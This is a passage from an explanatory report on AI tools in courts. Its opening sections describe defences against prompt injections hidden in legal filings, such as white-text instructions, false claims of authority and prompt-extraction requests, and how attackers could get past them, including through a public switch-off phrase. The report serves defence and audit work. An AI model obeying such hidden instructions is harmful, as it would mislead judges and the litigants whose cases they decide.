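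Under the rules, the model may take instructions only from the user's direct messages. It must treat everything in a filing as material to analyse, even a command attributed to the CNJ. The user can mark where each document begins and ends or let the model identify the documents by their headings. TRF5 considers marking them the safest method. The model then looks for suspicious commands, false claims of authority, requests to reveal its instructions, invisible characters and doubtful citations.

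The model's response depends on how serious the sign of manipulation is. If it finds an isolated suspicious phrase, it reports the phrase and continues. If it finds an instruction to decide the case in a particular way, it must withhold the draft until the user types a set confirmation. Before delivering any answer, it checks that it has done what the user asked and rereads the text as an outside auditor would.

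Such instructions can make a model more likely to ignore the airline's sentence and warn the judge, but they can't guarantee either. The model receives the PSPIJ as text, just as it receives the filing, and no separate program makes it comply. TRF5 calls the protocol "apoio, não garantia" (support, not a guarantee) and warns that sophisticated attacks which adapt to known defences can get around a considerable share of them.

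The PSPIJ also has weaknesses that the CNJ's sequence avoids. The model usually receives only the extracted characters, so it can't detect that a sentence was white and can identify it only by its wording. An instruction phrased like an ordinary legal argument might show none of the listed signs. An instruction that has influenced the model's answer may also influence the model's review of that answer.

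The text of the PSPIJ is public, including the phrase that switches it off. The model is supposed to accept that phrase only in a direct message from the user. But to apply this rule, it has to work out whether the phrase came from the user, and hidden instructions exploit that step.

CIJMG published a shorter protective instruction on 5 May 2026, a week before the Parauapebas fine. If the model detects a hidden instruction, it must report the text and the people responsible, then draft a section that fines the party the legal maximum and notifies the bar and prosecutors. Drafting the penalty is risky because a false alarm would give the judge a ready-made punishment for an innocent party, and a judge who reduced the fine might still start from the maximum. It also fits poorly with CIJMG's own advice that the judge should first ask the party whether the petition contains a hidden instruction,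 since this type of fine requires a warning. The reporting step would be useful by itself.

### What have courts put into use?

Some courts acted before the CNJ did. Rondônia's state court, TJRO (2025), published a technical note on hidden instructions in November 2025, almost seven months before the CNJ's. Galileu's alert in Parauapebas, still the best-documented success of a court's defences, also came before the CNJ's note. The alert shows that Galileu caught one crude instruction in a real case, but not how many others it would catch.

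Courts have reported a few further steps since June. Paraíba's state court adopted new measures on 21 July to stop people manipulating its AI tools, according to PB Agora's *Prompt Injection*. The policy centre of Acre's state court endorsed both the PSPIJ and CIJMG's recommendations the same month. The court has its own assistant, ADA, which analyses documents, transcribes hearings and drafts rulings, but the endorsement sets no date for adding the protections to it. The court cited the quality of the two documents' reasoning and reported no test, although TRF5 advises testing the PSPIJ locally before routine use.

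The technology committee of the Superior Court of Justice (STJ) discussed hidden instructions on 13 May, when an internal group was already drafting rules for outside AI tools, according to the court's minutes. On 3 June, the court's AI office presented a preliminary analysis of how to detect them, but the minutes give no figures. Two days later, Ferraz (2026), in *Prompt injection no TJMG*, reported that the court had identified at least 11 affected cases from four states. By November, the court had found at least 40 affected filings.

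According to Bonin, Luis Felipe Salomão, a justice of the court, said at the time that all the systems that affect its daily work have barriers against this kind of fraud. The 40 filings show that the court can find some hidden instructions, but they don't show how many get past the barriers.

None of these courts appears to have published a test of its defences. A useful report would give the number and types of test filings, the share of hidden instructions that reached the model, the share that changed its answer, and the number of clean filings wrongly flagged. Courts have good reason to keep exact thresholds and the wording of successful attacks secret, because publishing them would help attackers, but overall rates would reveal much less.

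### Rules in Europe, India and China

The English judiciary's guidance of October 2025 warns judges about "white text", meaning prompts that a computer can read but a person can't see. It also reminds judges that they are personally responsible for whatever they issue in their name. It leaves the technical defences to whoever builds and approves the tools.

Kerala's policy gives Indian district courts a way to report faults in approved tools, which a judge could use to report a manipulated summary. The Chinese Supreme People's Court's 2022 opinions call for security assessments in general terms, but were issued before Shenzhen's courts began drafting with a language model. Courts in any of these countries may also have unpublished internal security rules.

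The EU's AI Act goes further than the CNJ by making its requirements binding. From December 2027, when the act's high-risk rules take effect, high-risk systems, including many court tools, will have to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. The act leaves the choice of methods largely to providers and technical standards, so a European court that buys a drafting tool before December 2027 would have to write its own requirements into the contract. The CNJ's list would be a reasonable place to start.

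## Who looks for errors in court AI, and what have they found?

Outsiders can learn about errors in court AI from developers' tests, inventories of the systems in use, independent audits, and cases in which parties or appeal judges found a mistake. Most of what is publicly known comes from the first and last of these. The inventories seldom record errors, and published independent audits of court AI in use are very hard to find.

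### What courts and developers report

The detailed test results for VICTOR, the system that sorts appeals at Brazil's Supreme Federal Court, come from its developers and cover stored appeals. In its 2018 management report, quoted by Depieri and Meier, the court said that VICTOR classifies five types of document in about 4 seconds with 94.13 percent accuracy, while an employee would need 44 minutes. In a thesis from the same year, Ferreira reported 94 percent accuracy on the first pages of documents. The court only began introducing VICTOR in August 2018, so the court's accuracy figure probably comes from a similar test rather than from daily use.

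The same court has reported accuracy above 90 percent for RAFA 2030, which labels lawsuits by the United Nations development goals they concern. The tool covers only four of the goals, because the others were rare in its training data. Its public website explains how it works and shows live statistics. On 29 June 2025 the tool was monitoring 3,801 lawsuits and had found 6,008 links to the goals. These statistics don't show how many labels are right, but the site shows that the court can run a public page about an AI system.

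According to the court's annual reports, VitórIA, which groups similar cases, helped identify 4 new themes in 2023 and 19 in 2024. To judge how often it errs, a reader would also need to know how many of its proposed groups staff rejected and how many real themes it missed.

The Chinese figures in earlier sections measure things such as speed and how often judges accept recommendations, and the accounts of Estonian and Indian systems contain no error rates.

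### Eleven questions about VICTOR

Coelho asked the court for more information about VICTOR. The study's main evidence is a list of 11 questions about the system's accuracy, who checks it, whether anyone could audit it and what the public is told.

The court took 27 working days to answer Coelho's questions. Coelho sent them on 5 May 2025 and wrote again on 19 and 28 May. On 30 May the court replied that such requests had to go through its ombudsman. Coelho resubmitted the questions there on 1 June, and the answers, which the technology department had prepared, arrived ten days later. By then Coelho had considered changing the subject of the thesis or treating the court's silence as its answer.

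Most answers were a sentence or two long. The figure of around 90 percent for the busiest themes came from this exchange. Besides speed, the court named "quality and balance" in assigning themes as a benefit, but gave no figures for this.

Coelho's main objection is that nobody outside the court can verify its checks on VICTOR. The court stores VICTOR's suggestions, but it didn't say who keeps them or for how long. It also didn't explain the errors behind the remaining 10 percent, or give any figure for less common themes. Coelho says the court might therefore admit one appeal and refuse another that raises the same constitutional question. Neither appellant would normally know about the other.

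The court told Coelho that it does not report on VICTOR's performance because staff supervise the system's suggestions, and that the same reason applies to all the AI systems it runs. By that reasoning, it would never have to publish an error rate for MARIA either, even though MARIA drafts text that justices may use in their decisions.

Coelho's study is mainly useful as a test of openness. It couldn't audit errors, because Coelho had only the court's description of its own system and no sample of appeals to check. Depieri and Meier similarly found no information in public documents on how the court had updated VICTOR since its early years, or on how many cases it had decided with VICTOR's help. Lawyers aren't told whether the system assessed their case.

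### What the inventories and the audit court show

The CNJ's Sinapses platform lets outsiders see which projects courts have registered and what they are for, which is enough to judge how risky a project's mistakes would be. Depieri and Meier summarise a study, which Meier co-wrote, of every tool on the platform's 2023 panel. The researchers classed 65 percent of the tools as low-risk, almost 30 percent as high-risk, and a few as so risky that courts shouldn't develop them. They used a draft of the rules that became Resolution 615, so some tools might be classed differently today.

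The register has much less information about whether a tool works. The state court of Ceará has been developing software that predicts whether a woman who has suffered domestic violence will be attacked again, using her answers to a national risk questionnaire and data from past cases. Depieri and Meier found no public information about its accuracy or any measures against bias. If the software rates a woman in danger as low-risk, she might not get protection in time, so an outsider would first want to know what share of women in danger it misses.

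Brazil's federal audit court, the Tribunal de Contas da União, has surveyed the use of AI across government. According to the law firm BMA, it counted 27 AI projects in operation in the judiciary in 2021 and another 29 in development. A web search for the audit court's work on judicial AI found this survey but no test of how often any system errs, though one may exist that the search missed. The CNJ's Resolution 615 could eventually make such tests available, because it requires the national AI committee to publish audit results every year.

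Universities have come closest to an independent audit, with the Los Angeles study in which law students rechecked default judgments that the court had granted without AI. The same method would work for rulings that a drafting tool helped to write.

### Mistakes that reached signed rulings

Some errors have become public because they appeared in a ruling. The table lists seven cases from four countries.

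| Ruling | What was wrong | How it came to light | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, federal judge, 2024 | False facts and invented case law in a conviction | A complaint to the inspectorate | Regional body shelved it; CNJ investigated; outcome confidential |
| Brazil, Maranhão state judge, August 2024 | Invented case law and generic reasons | A sudden jump in the judge's output | Disciplinary investigation |
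| Argentina, Chubut province, June 2025 | A chatbot's remark left in the text | Appeal judges reading the judgment | Conviction annulled, then the annulment reversed |
| US, New Jersey, June 2025 | Invented quotations, misstated case outcomes | A letter from the defendant's lawyer | Judge withdrew the opinion |
| US, Mississippi, July 2025 | Factual errors, including misquoted law | A motion from the defendants | Judge replaced the order |
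| India, trial court, August 2025 | Four precedents that don't exist | The losing side's challenge | High Court upheld the result; Supreme Court stepped in |
| India, company law tribunal | Invented material treated as precedent | Not known | Supreme Court set aside the ruling and the appeal judgment |

The Maranhão judge came under suspicion for issuing 969 decisions in August 2024, up from about 80 a month between January and July. That is 44 per working day, or one every 11 minutes in an eight-hour day. Inspectors who read the decisions found citations of cases that don't exist and reasons that ignored the evidence. Depieri and Meier write that the CNJ opened the investigation in October 2024, whereas the Blavatnik School of Government attributes it to the general inspectorate and dates it to 2025. Monitoring output is easy, but it would only catch someone who used AI as recklessly as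 this. It would miss a judge who went from 80 decisions a month to 100 and checked none of them, and that judge might even be praised for the increase.

### Two withdrawn orders in the United States

In both American cases, lawyers for the losing side reported the errors. In New Jersey, Judge Julien Neals had refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against the company CorMedix. Three weeks later, CorMedix's lawyer sent a letter listing fake quotations and misstated outcomes in the opinion, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*. The company wasn't asking the judge to reconsider, but Neals withdrew the opinion the next day.

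Neals (2025) wrote in a letter to the courts' administration that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission. Neals had banned this only verbally and has since put the ban in writing. In Mississippi, Judge Henry Wingate had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity to help draft the order. A second clerk must now review every draft, and staff must print each cited case and attach it. Together, the two judges' orders misquoted state law, named people who had no part in the case and attributed invented quotes to defendants, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*.

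Both judges said that an early draft had gone onto the public record by mistake, before the usual rounds of review and citation checks. If that is what happened, adding another reviewer will help only if the court's filing system blocks drafts that haven't been reviewed.

The judges also removed the faulty orders from public view. Senator Charles Grassley had asked them to restore the originals so that the record would show what had happened. Wingate refused, saying that someone without a lawyer might cite the order by mistake. That risk is real, but a large "withdrawn" stamp on every page would remove most of it, and anyone who wants to study AI errors needs the text. Wingate's original order is still public only because a party attached it as an exhibit to a later motion.

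Nobody appears to keep a national count of AI errors in U.S. courts. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told Senator Grassley that it knew "anecdotally" of judges taking action over suspected AI use in lawyers' filings, but didn't track these incidents systematically. Its letter also contains no count of AI errors in judges' own rulings.

### A conviction annulled, and the annulment reversed

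In June 2025 a judge in Esquel, in the Argentine province of Chubut, sentenced a man to two and a half years in prison for robbery. The defence appealed because it thought the evidence was weak, especially some security camera footage and an expert's comparison of that footage with the defendant, but its appeal didn't mention AI.

In *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025), the appeal judges of the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel found that the trial judge's reasons for accepting evidence included a sentence that a chatbot had obviously written to its user. In English it reads, "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste". The appeal judges annulled the conviction and ordered a new trial. They reasoned that because the judgment didn't disclose the use of AI, neither they nor the parties could tell what the trial judge had asked for or how much of the decision the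 judge had delegated. They added that without the leftover sentence they would never have found out that AI was used.

Many accounts of the case end with the annulment, but the prosecutors appealed. On 13 March 2026 the province's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, reversed the annulment in *Provincia del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*. The court held that an appeal court reviews the reasons a judge gives, not the private deliberation or the tools behind them. Judges must obey the province's rules on AI, which require human control and the protection of personal data, but breaking those rules voids a judgment only if the breach substantially affected a constitutional guarantee or caused a party concrete harm. The court sent the case back to a new panel to decide the defence's original complaints. Nine months after the conviction, no appeal court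 had yet ruled on whether the evidence was good enough.

*Copiar y pegar*, an article by Giammalva Bonfigli, compares the annulment with T-323, the Colombian ruling on ChatGPT. Both courts cited a defendant's right to be judged by the judge the law designates as grounds for limiting AI. This right is hard to enforce under the Chubut ruling that now stands, because a defendant who finds a chatbot's remark in the judgment must also show that it did harm, and usually won't have the prompts that might prove the harm.

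### Does a fake citation void a ruling?

Indian judges have disagreed about how much it matters when a court order cites fake precedents. In one civil suit, the defendants told the High Court that four precedents in the trial court's order did not exist. The High Court agreed that AI had produced them and warned trial courts to be careful, but upheld the order because it thought the result was right. The Supreme Court of India took up the case in *Gummadi Usha Rani & Another Versus Sure Mallikarjuna Rao & Another* (2026) and said that its concern was the process of judging, not the outcome. It stopped the trial court from proceeding on a disputed commissioner's report in the meantime. It also said that a decision based on fake judgments would be misconduct, not just an error, according to Telangana Today's *Supreme Court flags use of fake AI verdicts by trial court* (2026).

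The trial judge may not have used AI. The High Court's warning, as quoted by Verdictum (2026), concerns courts' own use of AI tools, but *Use Of AI-Generated Fake Judgments* (Shrivastava, 2026) reports that a litigant had cited the non-existent judgments. If the judge copied them from a filing, the error was not checking a party's citations, and an audit of the court's software would not have found it.

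The Supreme Court of India went further in a later case, *Pooja Ramesh Singh Versus Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd. & Anr* (2026). It set aside both a company law tribunal's judgment that relied on invented material and the judgment on appeal from it, to protect the integrity of the process. The Supreme Court's judgment opens with the words "yet again", which suggests that the judges think the problem has become common.

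These approaches give litigants different reasons to look for errors. If courts uphold a ruling whenever the result seems right, a losing party gains little from proving that a citation is fake. If a fake citation voids the ruling, losing parties will check every reference, but some will win a new hearing over a mistake that didn't affect the result. A court could reduce this conflict by recording every confirmed error in a public register, whether or not it sets the ruling aside.

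In early 2025 a lawyer in São Paulo asked ChatGPT whether AI had written a judge's decision. It answered that there was a "medium to large probability", and the lawyer appealed on that basis. The state court rightly found this evidence insufficient, because a chatbot can't reliably tell whether AI wrote a text. In a South African case, lawyers cited nine precedents, only two of which existed. Mawson (2026) recounts in *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready* that the judge typed one of the doubtful citations into ChatGPT, which said the case was real and relevant. Newer models do better, but looking up a citation in an official database settles whether the case exists.

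### Why appeals miss most errors

Almost every mistake in the table was visible in the ruling. Someone could look up the precedent or notice a chatbot's remarks in the text. None of the cases involved a wrong triage label, a poor search result or a document missing from a summary. Most are known to involve general chatbots, so we can't use them to estimate how often tools built for courts, such as Logos or Galileu, make mistakes.

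Appeals are especially unlikely to reveal triage errors, since rulings seldom mention the software's label. If software puts our airline passenger's claim in the wrong group and the court suspends the claim, the passenger may wait years for a judgment to appeal.

Many people also never appeal. The passenger may decide that 300 reais isn't worth another year. A debtor who never opened the court's letter won't read the order carefully, and a Shanghai suspect who pleaded guilty after hearing the software's prediction has little left to contest. The winning side has no reason to report an error in its favour.

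A hypothetical example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose AI causes a serious error in 1,000 of 100,000 rulings. Half of these errors are visible in the text, and the rest are hidden.

| | Visible errors | Hidden errors |
|---|---|---|
| Rulings affected | 500 | 500 |
| Losing party appeals | 150 | 50 |
| Appeal court identifies the error | 120 | 5 |

The appeals reveal 125 errors, one in eight of the total. A court that relied on appeals would estimate an error rate of 0.125 percent when the true rate is 1 percent. It would also conclude that 96 percent of errors are visible ones, such as fake citations, and would probably spend its money on citation checkers.

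Disclosing the use of AI makes some errors visible that would otherwise stay hidden. In August 2026 another South African judge had to decide whether a bank had credited a customer's car payments. The judge had ChatGPT reconcile the customer's records with the bank's ledger, then checked the result. The judgment disclosed both steps, so the customer knew exactly which calculation to redo if the reconciliation was wrong.

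### What 300 clean outputs prove

An audit avoids these distortions by choosing cases at random, including those in which nobody complained. Suppose an auditor compares 300 randomly chosen summaries with the case files and finds no serious error. If the true error rate is p, the chance of drawing 300 clean summaries is:

(1 − p)^300

This chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 1 percent. So at the usual 95 percent confidence, a rate of 1 percent is just compatible with the result, and higher rates are unlikely. The shortcut an earlier section used for translations, dividing 3 by the sample size, comes from this formula, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

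A rate of 1 percent sounds low, but over a million summaries it means 10,000 errors. The real number could also be zero. To narrow the range, the auditor has to read more, here at 15 minutes per summary:

| Summaries checked, no errors found | Highest plausible error rate | Errors in a million summaries | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 75 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 750 hours |
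| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 7,500 hours |

Almost any court could do what the first row describes. The last row would take four or five people a full year, which may be justified for a system that affects prison sentences but hardly for one that labels airline claims.

If the auditor finds 3 errors in 300, the best estimate of the error rate is 1 percent, with a plausible range of 0.2 to 2.9 percent. All these figures assume the auditor notices every error in the sample. If auditors miss half of them, the true rate could be 2 percent even if they find no errors in a sample of 300.

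An average error rate can also hide a much higher rate for one group. If only 3 of the 300 summaries concern people without a lawyer and all 3 are correct, the error rate for that group could still be as high as 63 percent. An auditor concerned about this group should draw a separate sample of its cases.

### What a minimal public audit would report

A useful audit report could fit on one page. At a minimum, it would state:

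- the system and version, its task and the period covered
- how many outputs the system produced, and how the auditor drew the sample
- what counted as an error, including omissions
- who checked the sample, whether they first formed their own view from the file, and how often two checkers disagreed
- the number of errors of each kind, with the plausible range
- how many of those errors the judge or clerk had already corrected
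- what the court changed as a result

To audit a sorting system like VICTOR, the auditor would need separate samples of the cases it flagged and the cases it didn't. For a drafting tool, the number of errors that judges had already corrected matters most, because it measures human review as well as the software.

A report on a summarising tool might show, for instance, that 9 of 600 sampled summaries left out a document that mattered to the outcome, and that judges noticed 5 of these omissions before signing but missed the other 4. If the tool wrote 214,000 summaries in the period sampled, judges probably missed around 1,400 such omissions, with a plausible range of about 400 to 3,600. No court described so far has published a figure like this for a system in use.

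An auditor can compare a summary with the file without asking the judge anything. This matters because judges may object that an audit intrudes on their deliberations, which the Chubut court was anxious to protect. Counting corrections requires access to the drafts and the signed rulings, but confidentiality needn't prevent this if the auditors work inside the court and publish only totals.

A harder problem is what to do about the four litigants in the sample whose judges missed the omission. They don't know that anything went wrong, and their deadline to appeal may have passed. The court should decide before the audit starts whether it will tell such litigants and reopen their cases, because it will be tempted to do neither once it knows that the sample implies more than a thousand others like them.
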